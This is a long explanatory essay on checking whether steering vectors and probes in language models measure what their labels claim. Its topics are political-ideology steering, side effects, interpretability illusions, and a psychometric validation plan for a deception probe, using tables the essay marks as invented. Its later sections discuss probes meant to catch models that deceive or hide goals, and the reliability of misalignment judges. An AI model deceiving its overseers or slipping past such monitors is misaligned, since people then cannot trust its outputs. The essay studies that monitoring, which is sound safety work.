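In the first experiment, the steered models judged whether 240 short policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the names of members of Congress. Zhang expected a model pushed to the right to call more of them liberal, because they would now lie to its left. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and the average judgement, with a negative value where the model behaved as expected. (The numerical coding in the paper's text would reverse these signs, but its table caption and its chart for Llama-2 support this reading.)

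| Attention heads steered | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only seven steering strengths, so it has to exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant, and ten of the fifteen do. A correlation near −1 shows that the judgements changed steadily with steering strength, but it doesn't measure how much they changed. A random direction with a small, smooth effect could produce the same correlation, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. The change was large for at least Llama-2 with 32 heads, which classified most statements as conservative at one extreme of steering strength and liberal at the other.

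Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite. Zhang suggests that this model represents its own ideology and the bias it perceives as one axis. A simpler explanation is that steering to the right makes the word "conservative" more likely whatever the question is. The Llama-2 result is clear, but it fits the label "Republican" as well as "conservative", since partisans also find bias on the other side.

In the second experiment, the models answered as a liberal or a conservative choosing between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The liberal persona overwhelmingly chose Biden at every steering strength. With the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama-2 vote for Biden more often, while Llama-3.1 shifted toward Trump and Qwen-2.5 barely changed. Both "conservative" and "Republican" predict more votes for Trump, so the Llama-2 result fits neither label. But the prompt had already assigned the model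 a persona, and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently override steering vectors, so these votes may be a poor test of any label.

Zhang also asked Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally, and the results again fit either name for the direction. Steering to the left made the rewrites more liberal, with phrases such as "systemic oppression", and steering to the right made them more conservative but less coherent.

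In a thesis also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) acknowledges that the design "cannot fully separate ideology from politician-centered cues". Zhang argues that because the direction works on so many tasks, the models must have fused party and ideology. They may have, but a probe that mixed two separate attributes would also work on those tasks.

In the thesis, Zhang steered Janus-Pro, a model that generates images, to the left while it drew Hillary Clinton, and the image showed her in a Zhongshan suit, the style associated with Mao Zedong. "Left-wing" explains the suit much better than "Democrat" does, so the image helps a little to distinguish the two labels. But it is a single image, made at more than three times the highest steering strength in the text experiments.

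### When steering fails

A steering vector can work on average and still have no effect, or the opposite of the effect its name implies, on many individual prompts. Braun found that two properties of the training examples predict how reliable a vector will be. Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference between two activation vectors, and steering is more reliable when these differences point in similar directions. It is also more reliable when the two sets of examples are well separated along the finished vector.

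Both can be computed before any steering, and low agreement can indicate a problem with the label as well as the method. If half the differences for "caution" are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither, and "caution" may be covering two things.

Failure to steer doesn't always count against a label. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied the method to two open models and found that some traits, including patience and all nine "agentic" ones, were already part of the models' default behaviour. Steering can't raise a trait much if it is already near its maximum. By contrast, steering could increase all ten undesirable traits. Personality directions that easily changed one model's behaviour had little effect on the other's.

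### Effects the label doesn't mention

The most thorough measurement of side effects is by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They computed directions for 67 behaviours in three open models by subtracting averages, and a language model scored every steered answer on all 67. Between 47 and 52 of the directions changed their target behaviour as intended. Those directions also changed an average of 22 to 33 other behaviours each, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

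About 64% of the variance in these effects followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or terser. A direction named "initiative" affected 36 other behaviours in one model. If it mostly makes answers longer and more elaborate, "elaboration" might be a better name. However, a language model produced the scores, and human raters reproduced its ordering on only four of 15 headline behaviours.

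Some side effects of steering fit the label. A more thorough answer will usually be less concise, so a loss of concision is no evidence against the label "thoroughness". Other effects are harder to reconcile with the labels. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

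The cosine between two steering vectors can't predict such a pair, because it is the same in both directions. Cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how steering at one layer would change activations at a later layer, where probes for the other behaviours measure the effect. For the largest predicted effects, this method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

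*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a clear case of failed discriminant validity. Yap built five vectors for traits of an AI agent and tested them on 50 tasks in which a Qwen model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The vectors were nearly perpendicular. The table shows their effects in standard deviations.

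| Steered towards | Effect on that trait | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 |

No vector had its largest effect on its own trait alone, and two moved their own trait the wrong way. Yap concludes that all five mainly change one disposition, to act rather than ask.

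The measures exaggerate this effect. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that did nothing would get a perfect score. The persistence and risk vectors mostly suppressed action, which probably explains their values of 1.29. The autonomy vector has better support, because it raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10 per task and reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12.

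Side effects can also reflect a real connection between two concepts. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along two axes of cultural values and found that the unintended axis moved 0.72 to 0.81 times as much as the intended one. The two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries. As with party and ideology in Congress, the models could have learned the connection from the world, or the method could have mixed two concepts that the models represent separately.

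### Random directions and plain prompts

Pushing a model in any direction might disturb it enough to change its answers. Random directions of the same length test for that, and in Ong and colleagues' experiments they changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the steering effects depended on the particular directions. But a direction that represented "Republican" rather than "conservative" would also change scores more than a random one, so this control can't show which label is correct.

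Comparing steering with prompting is a more demanding test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether directions for 500 concepts could detect those concepts in text and steer two Gemma models to write about them. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

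| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Both Zhang and Kim et al. steered with probe weights, so a weak result may come from the type of vector rather than a wrong label. A direction can also score low despite having an effect, because it may have produced the concept but ruined the sentence.

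Sometimes a direction steers poorly because its label is poor. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, and they acknowledge that these descriptions are often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used supervision to select and label features, which steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning.

Newer methods have caught up with prompting on the original benchmark, but with more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without doing more damage elsewhere. The damage tended to grow on unfamiliar prompts. When the prompts changed from English to four other languages, steering the smaller model with the difference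 of averages still increased expression of the concept by 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits, but coherence across its tests was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

These comparisons are mostly about whether steering is a good way to control a model. A direction could control a model poorly and still have the right label. For checking labels, prompting is more useful as a reference, because it shows what else changes when the model is told to be thorough or conservative.

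### A route the network doesn't normally use

Steering can also succeed through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary processing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is the third plus twice the second. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

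Their method, patching, replaces the part of one input's activations along a direction with the corresponding part from another input. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The network normally carries its input to the output only through the third activation, which hasn't changed, so the patch only appears to have moved the value 5 across. The disconnected first activation supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant second activation carried it to the output.

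Removing this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0. The same would happen if the direction had carried the signal, so removal doesn't expose the illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model reads about two people, Mary and John, up to the point where John hands a drink to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". They searched one layer's internal activations for a direction that would reverse the model's preference between the two names. Patching the best one reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the *whole* set of activations, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference instead. When they took out the part of the direction that can't reach the output, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with 140.7% before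 and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

They concede that in the three-activation network the illusion depends on the choice of axes. A suitable rotation makes the suspect direction look like the real channel, and vice versa. They think this defence is less plausible in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Vectors trained to change the output are probably the most prone to work through routes the network doesn't normally use, because training can settle on any route that works. A difference of average activations, by contrast, has no component along an activation that never varies. Many of the stronger methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison use trained vectors, so a better steering score can come with weaker evidence about what the network normally uses.

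### Outcomes on which the names disagree

Like new texts, steering can test a name only through outcomes on which its rivals disagree. For a direction fitted to DW-NOMINATE, "conservative" and "Republican" are the obvious rivals, and Llama-3.1's behaviour suggests adding a direction that merely promotes the word "conservative". Steering to the right should then have these effects:

| Outcome | "Conservative" | "Republican" | Promotes the word |
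|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses Trump over Biden | more | more | no change |
| Backs a tax rise proposed by a Republican president | less | more | no change |
| Backs a tax cut proposed by Democratic leaders | more | less | no change |
| Prefers the hardliner in a Republican primary | more | no change | no change |
| Calls a neutral statement "conservative" | less | less | more |

Only the middle three rows separate ideology from party. They resemble McCarty's evidence from disagreements among Republicans over their own administration's proposals.

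This test requires a model that can distinguish conservatism from party loyalty. Before steering, a researcher can prompt it to answer as a conservative with no party, and then as a loyal Republican with no fixed principles. If the answers to the tax questions don't differ, the model is too crude for this test or the questions are badly written. If they do, the researcher can compare the steered answers with both sets. The researcher should also ask the same questions while steering along random directions, at strengths that keep the text coherent.

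Researchers need to measure more than one outcome because a mixed direction can appear to have no effect if they measure only one. In the example with c and r, the mixed direction left support for the tax rise unchanged but raised the slant rating by 2. Half the difference between the two changes, (2 − 0)/2 = 1, is the change in c, and half their sum, (2 + 0)/2 = 1, is the change in r. Real outcomes won't be this linear, but if a direction raises the slant rating without changing support for the tax rise, a researcher should suspect that it is partly about party.

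## How would a full check of one direction be run?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a language model's answers and says that the probe's direction measures deception. Before collecting more data, the researcher should write down what deception means, what else the direction might measure, and which results would show that the label is wrong.

### What the label predicts

Smith and colleagues' definition is a reasonable start: deception is systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. The nearest rival is saying something false without meaning to mislead anyone, as in a wrong guess or a line of fiction. "Innocent falsehood" is a convenient name for it. If a probe scores lies above true answers, both names fit, but they make different predictions elsewhere:

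| Conversation | If the direction measures deception | If it measures innocent falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The questions get harder | no change | score rises |
| The model gains if the user believes something false | score rises | no change |
| The user already knows the answers | score falls | no change |
| The model misleads the user with true statements | high score | low score |
| The answers get longer | no change | no change |

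Cronbach and Meehl call a stated set of expected relations like these a nomological network. This one is very small, but it includes results that would count against the label.

Setting a maximum acceptable correlation with the rival is harder. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that there is no principled threshold. It treats a tool as suspect if it predicts outcomes tied to something else as well as it predicts those tied to what it was built to measure. The researcher can follow that rule and decide in advance to drop the label if the probe tracks innocent falsehood as well as it tracks deception, or if giving the model a motive to mislead doesn't raise the score.

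### Two traits and three methods

Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait–multimethod matrix for this kind of comparison. It is a table of correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. They treat every measure as a combination of a trait and a method, because a score reflects the method used as well as the trait it was meant to measure.

Here the traits are deception and innocent falsehood, and the methods are probes, human judges and the model's own reports. The researcher collects 400 conversations of ten answers each and gives every conversation six scores, one for each trait by each method. Scoring single answers would push the two traits towards a negative correlation, because the same false statement can't be both a lie and an innocent mistake.

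The researcher averages the deception probe's scores over the ten answers and does the same with a second probe, trained on wrong guesses and lines of fiction. The judges see each conversation next to the model's answers to the same questions under a neutral prompt, which gives them some evidence of what the model believes. For the self-reports, the researcher asks the model how often it tried to mislead the user and, separately, how often it said something false without meaning to.

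Different people should judge the two traits. In one study that Campbell and Fiske describe, the same observers rated people's popularity and their expansiveness (how many others they liked) in a single task. The two ratings correlated at 0.84, while ratings of popularity in two different settings correlated at only 0.66.

All the correlations below are invented. D stands for deception and F for innocent falsehood. Bold figures are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. Figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is with itself.

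| | Probe D | Probe F | Judges D | Judges F | Report D | Report F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe D | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Probe F | 0.23 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Judges D | **0.47** | 0.09 | (0.85) | | | |
| Judges F | 0.10 | **0.45** | 0.26 | (0.85) | | |
| Report D | **0.42** | 0.08 | **0.47** | 0.10 | (0.70) | |
| Report F | 0.08 | **0.36** | 0.09 | **0.45** | 0.30 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske say the bold correlations should be well above zero, and here they run from 0.36 to 0.47. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.08 to 0.10.

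The bold figures must also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the *same* method, which is a harder requirement. The deception probe passes because it correlates at 0.42 with reported deception, while the two probes correlate at 0.23 with each other and the two kinds of report at 0.30.

Finally, the traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them. Two traits have only one relation between them, so there is no pattern to compare. A proper test would need a third trait, such as how uncertain the model is.

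Now suppose that the correlations involving the probes are different and everything else in the matrix stays the same. These figures are also invented:

| | Probe D | Probe F |
|---|---|---|
| The other probe | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Judges D | **0.47** | 0.44 |
| Judges F | 0.50 | **0.51** |
| Report D | **0.42** | 0.40 |
| Report F | 0.40 | **0.41** |

The deception probe still correlates at 0.47 with judged deception and 0.42 with reported deception, so a paper that gave only those two numbers would look equally convincing in both cases. But the probe tracks innocent falsehood just as well, and the two probes correlate more strongly with each other than with anything else. They probably both detect falsehood of any kind. Since the judges and the model's reports still separate the two traits, the problem is more likely to be in the probes than in the concept of deception.

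Many of the real matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected were at least this bad. In data published in 1934, children's ratings of their schoolmates' honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty.

Some gaps between correlations are too small to interpret. With 400 conversations, the difference between 0.47 and 0.50 could be chance, though the difference between 0.47 and 0.10 is far too large for that. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that Campbell and Fiske's guidelines include no significance tests and no way to separate real relations from measurement error. Marsh and colleagues add both by measuring every combination of trait and method with several items and fitting a model to the items.

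### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error lowers correlations, so two measures of the same thing can agree poorly just because one of them is noisy. According to Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Charles Spearman showed how to correct for this in 1904. The correction uses each measure's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that isn't random error. If r is the observed correlation between x and y, and their reliabilities are r_xx and r_yy, then

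corrected r = r / √(r_xx · r_yy).

This works because independent random errors add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them. The deception probe and reported deception have an observed correlation of 0.42 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, so the corrected correlation is 0.42/√(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.56.

The reliability needed here is better measured by comparing a probe's scores on two halves of each conversation's answers, with an adjustment for the shorter length, than by running the probe twice on the same text. Repeated runs give identical scores even if reliability in this sense is below 1.

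The correlations with the rival need the same correction, which can reverse the result. Suppose the deception probe correlates at 0.42 with reported deception and at 0.35 with reported innocent falsehood, so the label seems to pass narrowly. If the reports of innocent falsehood have a reliability of only 0.4, measurement error has lowered the second correlation more than the first. The corrected figures are 0.56 for deception and 0.35/√0.32, or 0.62, for innocent falsehood.

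For the schoolchildren's honesty, the reliabilities were 0.80 for the ratings and 0.38 for the word-association test. Correcting for them raises the correlation only from 0.12 to about 0.22, so noise doesn't explain that failure.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, cites Muchinsky's 1996 cautions that correcting a correlation for measurement error doesn't improve the measures or their power to predict, and that corrected correlations aren't suited to significance tests. A company that used the probe to monitor a model would be using the noisy score, not the corrected correlation.

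### Other groups, prompts and models

If half the conversations begin with an instruction to lie, measures that respond to that instruction will correlate with each other. The researcher should recompute the matrix separately for conversations with and without the instruction, and within each topic, as political scientists do when they analyse each party on its own.

Near-perfect separation of the two kinds of conversation would be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl say that an intelligence-test item that correlated at 0.95 with schoolchildren's age would be suspect, because children of different ages should overlap in intelligence. A model told to lie doesn't always do so, so deception scores from the two kinds of conversation should overlap too.

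*EviDial* (2026), which is about predicting depression, shows how much a within-group check can change a matrix. Its traits are nine symptoms, its methods are five protocols, and the scores record whether each symptom could be assessed. On average, different methods correlated at 0.738 for the same symptom, and different symptoms correlated at 0.309 within the same method. After the researchers subtracted each participant's own average, these figures became 0.620 and −0.069. Much of the correlation between symptoms had therefore come from some participants having higher scores on everything, while most of the agreement about particular symptoms survived. (Subtracting the average of nine unrelated scores pushes their correlations towards −1/8, so the small negative figure doesn't mean that the symptoms exclude one another.)

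The researcher also needs to vary the training examples, because they fix a probe's direction much as anchors fix the axes of a voting space. The researcher can train a second deception probe on lies from a different source and add its scores to the matrix. *The Truth Was Never Gone (2026)* recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside those of refitted probes. If the frozen direction fails under a new prompt but a refitted probe works, the activations still contain the information along a different direction. The label "deception" then applies to the original direction only under the original kind of prompt.

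To test the label on another model, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure with the same predictions, because the two models have different activation spaces and the direction can't be copied. Results may differ just because the new probe is weaker. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, removing the direction for giving in to a user had no effect in the small Qwen model, where the direction's validation score was 0.632, or in another model, where it was 0.710. In a third model, where the score was 0.778, removing the direction made the model change its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but if a label fails on a second model, the researcher should test it again with a better probe before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

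### A study that validated its probes first

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran several of these checks on a different question. They tested whether language models' ratings of their own states, which researchers sometimes ask for when assessing a model's welfare, agree with probes for four states: wellbeing (sad or happy), interest, focus and impulsivity.

They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. To train a probe, they had the model answer neutral questions under two opposite system prompts, such as sad and happy. They subtracted the average activations under one prompt from those under the other, then divided each coordinate by its variance so that a few highly variable coordinates wouldn't dominate the direction.

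They checked the probes in two ways before using them to judge the ratings. In the steering test, a judge model compared two replies steered in opposite directions and chose which one better expressed the state. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 97% across the 32 combinations of model and state, with a median of 82%. In the other test, they told the models to answer in a particular way, such as the happiest way possible, then removed the instruction and scored the reply. The probe scores moved in the expected direction in all 32 combinations, and the change was significant in 31.

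These tests are good for checking whether a probe is related to its label, but weaker for checking whether it measures the labelled state rather than a similar one, because the judge compared replies only on the state being steered. For example, steering towards "happy" might also have made the replies sound more interested.

After every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They asked in a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect later turns. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and compared the result with the probe's readings before and after the question.

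| Result | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating per standard deviation of probe score, in standard deviations | 0.02–0.11 | 0.09–0.33 |
| Combinations with a significant positive association | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Variance in ratings explained by the probe, in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

People assessing a model's welfare would want to know the probe score before the question is asked, but the ratings barely tracked it. Over ten turns, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the ratings rose. Asking the question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its value at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last response moved it just as far, so the shift isn't specific to questions about feelings.

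The ratings also did not distinguish the four states. Even after the question, a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give about 8. In Llama 8B, the wellbeing rating's association was 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A comparison with shuffled labels found that ratings were slightly more associated with their own probes than with the others, but the difference was far too small to treat the four ratings as measures of four states.

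Ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while the probe scores from before the question had an average correlation of −0.10. This suggests that the models tend to give high or low ratings regardless of the state, which Campbell and Fiske would count as a method effect. Larger models had less of this tendency, but their ratings didn't track the matching probes any better.

Steering along a probe changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. This is causal evidence that the models can use these directions to produce ratings, but the ratings still weren't specific to the states named in the questions.

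Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than an internal state. They also note that a probe score taken after the question may partly reflect the rating itself, because the model computes both in the same pass. A deception study that asks the model whether it lied should therefore take its probe scores before asking.

### Proposals for routine checks

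*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of tests for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages. Social scientists use distances between embeddings to measure things like novelty, creativity and bias. The paper reviews 17 influential papers that do this. Only one fully showed that its score agreed with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out that the score reflected something else, such as topic or style.

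Researchers would define the concept and list the likely confounders before building a measure. They would then report at least how stable the score is under small changes of method, how well the confounders predict it, and whether adding the score to the confounders improves the prediction of human labels. Where possible, they would also report how well the score agrees with an independent measure and with later outcomes.

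Li and colleagues illustrate two of these tests with a score for gratitude in short texts. Eight versions of the score agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85. Topic features predicted 78% of its variance, which they take as a sign that the score can largely be recovered from confounders. However, they computed the topic features from word frequencies, and the texts with the highest scores were "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks". People express gratitude with those words, so it seems wrong to treat them as a confounder. A researcher studying deception must likewise decide whether to treat talk of secrets as a confounder, since it often accompanies lies but isn't part of the definition of deception.

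Another of their suggestions, which suits probes well, is to have a language model rewrite each text to remove the concept but keep the topic, then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. For deception, the rewrite could keep the false statement but make it an honest mistake. The difference between the scores would then reflect intent, provided that the rewriting changed nothing else.

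Freiesleben proposes a similar procedure for benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning. Researchers would write down the nomological network, build and check tests of narrow tasks, see whether the correlations match the network, and revise whatever doesn't fit. Psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, but running more benchmarks on the same models is easy.

The revision step is the hardest, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually doubt the test first. For a deception probe, that means retraining the probe before redefining deception. A researcher who is free to revise either one can also make almost any label seem to fit, so the revised version has to be checked on new data.

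Using the matrix doesn't guarantee a sound interpretation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two text-analysis tools that score posts on psychological traits. Across posts, the tools' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06. The paper attributes this to "calibration differences", but a correlation doesn't change when one tool's scores are consistently higher or more spread out than the other's. The paper also reports an average correlation of 0.71 between the tools' trait profiles within each post. That could happen if both tools score the same traits high in nearly every post, even if they disagree about which posts show more of a trait.

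### Objections to borrowing from psychometrics

All three methods may share a bias, and Campbell and Fiske accept that complete independence is rare. If alarming topics raise every score, all the correlations between methods rise together, and the same-trait ones can still stand out. But if talk of secrets and betrayal raises the deception scores from the probe, the judges and the model, and no other scores, then only the correlations for deception rise, and the matrix passes even if no method responds to intent.

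More methods of the same type won't solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* built its matrix from two questionnaires that the models answered about themselves, so a habit of agreeing with statements could affect both. The paper therefore also compared the models' answers with ratings of 2,500 of their responses, and the gap in its title appeared in that comparison. For deception, it would help to add a measure that involves no opinion about the text, such as how much the model's answers change when it can no longer benefit from lying.

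Replacing human judges with a language model creates other problems. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had different judge models score the same outputs for misalignment. The measured rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how the researchers treated scores exactly at the threshold. They also found that 18% of the scenario prompts in DeceptionBench lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive, although its creators had reported 97.1% agreement with humans.

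A network of expected relations is also hard to write for a concept that has no agreed theory. Gupta and colleagues note that deception depends on intention, which is difficult to define, and that researchers often define the same word differently. Deception also may not be a single trait. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three for only eight of them.

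The procedure doesn't need a finished theory, though. Campbell and Fiske say that one possible reason methods disagree is that the trait isn't a single thing, and that such a failure may lead to better concepts. If a researcher's matrix works for lies told for gain but not for lies told to please the user, the researcher can narrow the label to lies told for gain.

Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their own measures against nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. This is a reason not to trust a probe just because its creators use psychometric terms, but it isn't an argument against doing the tests.

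The most practical objection is that a probe can be useful even if its label is wrong. This is true for the "weak hope" that Cooney and colleagues describe. A company that uses a probe only to choose which conversations to review just needs to keep checking the probe's error rate on similar conversations.

But Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor often has to make predictions about situations where nobody has tried the test. Safety researchers who rely on the "strong hope" are in the same position. They don't know the probe's error rate on a new model that may have a hidden goal, so their argument depends on the probe measuring deception.
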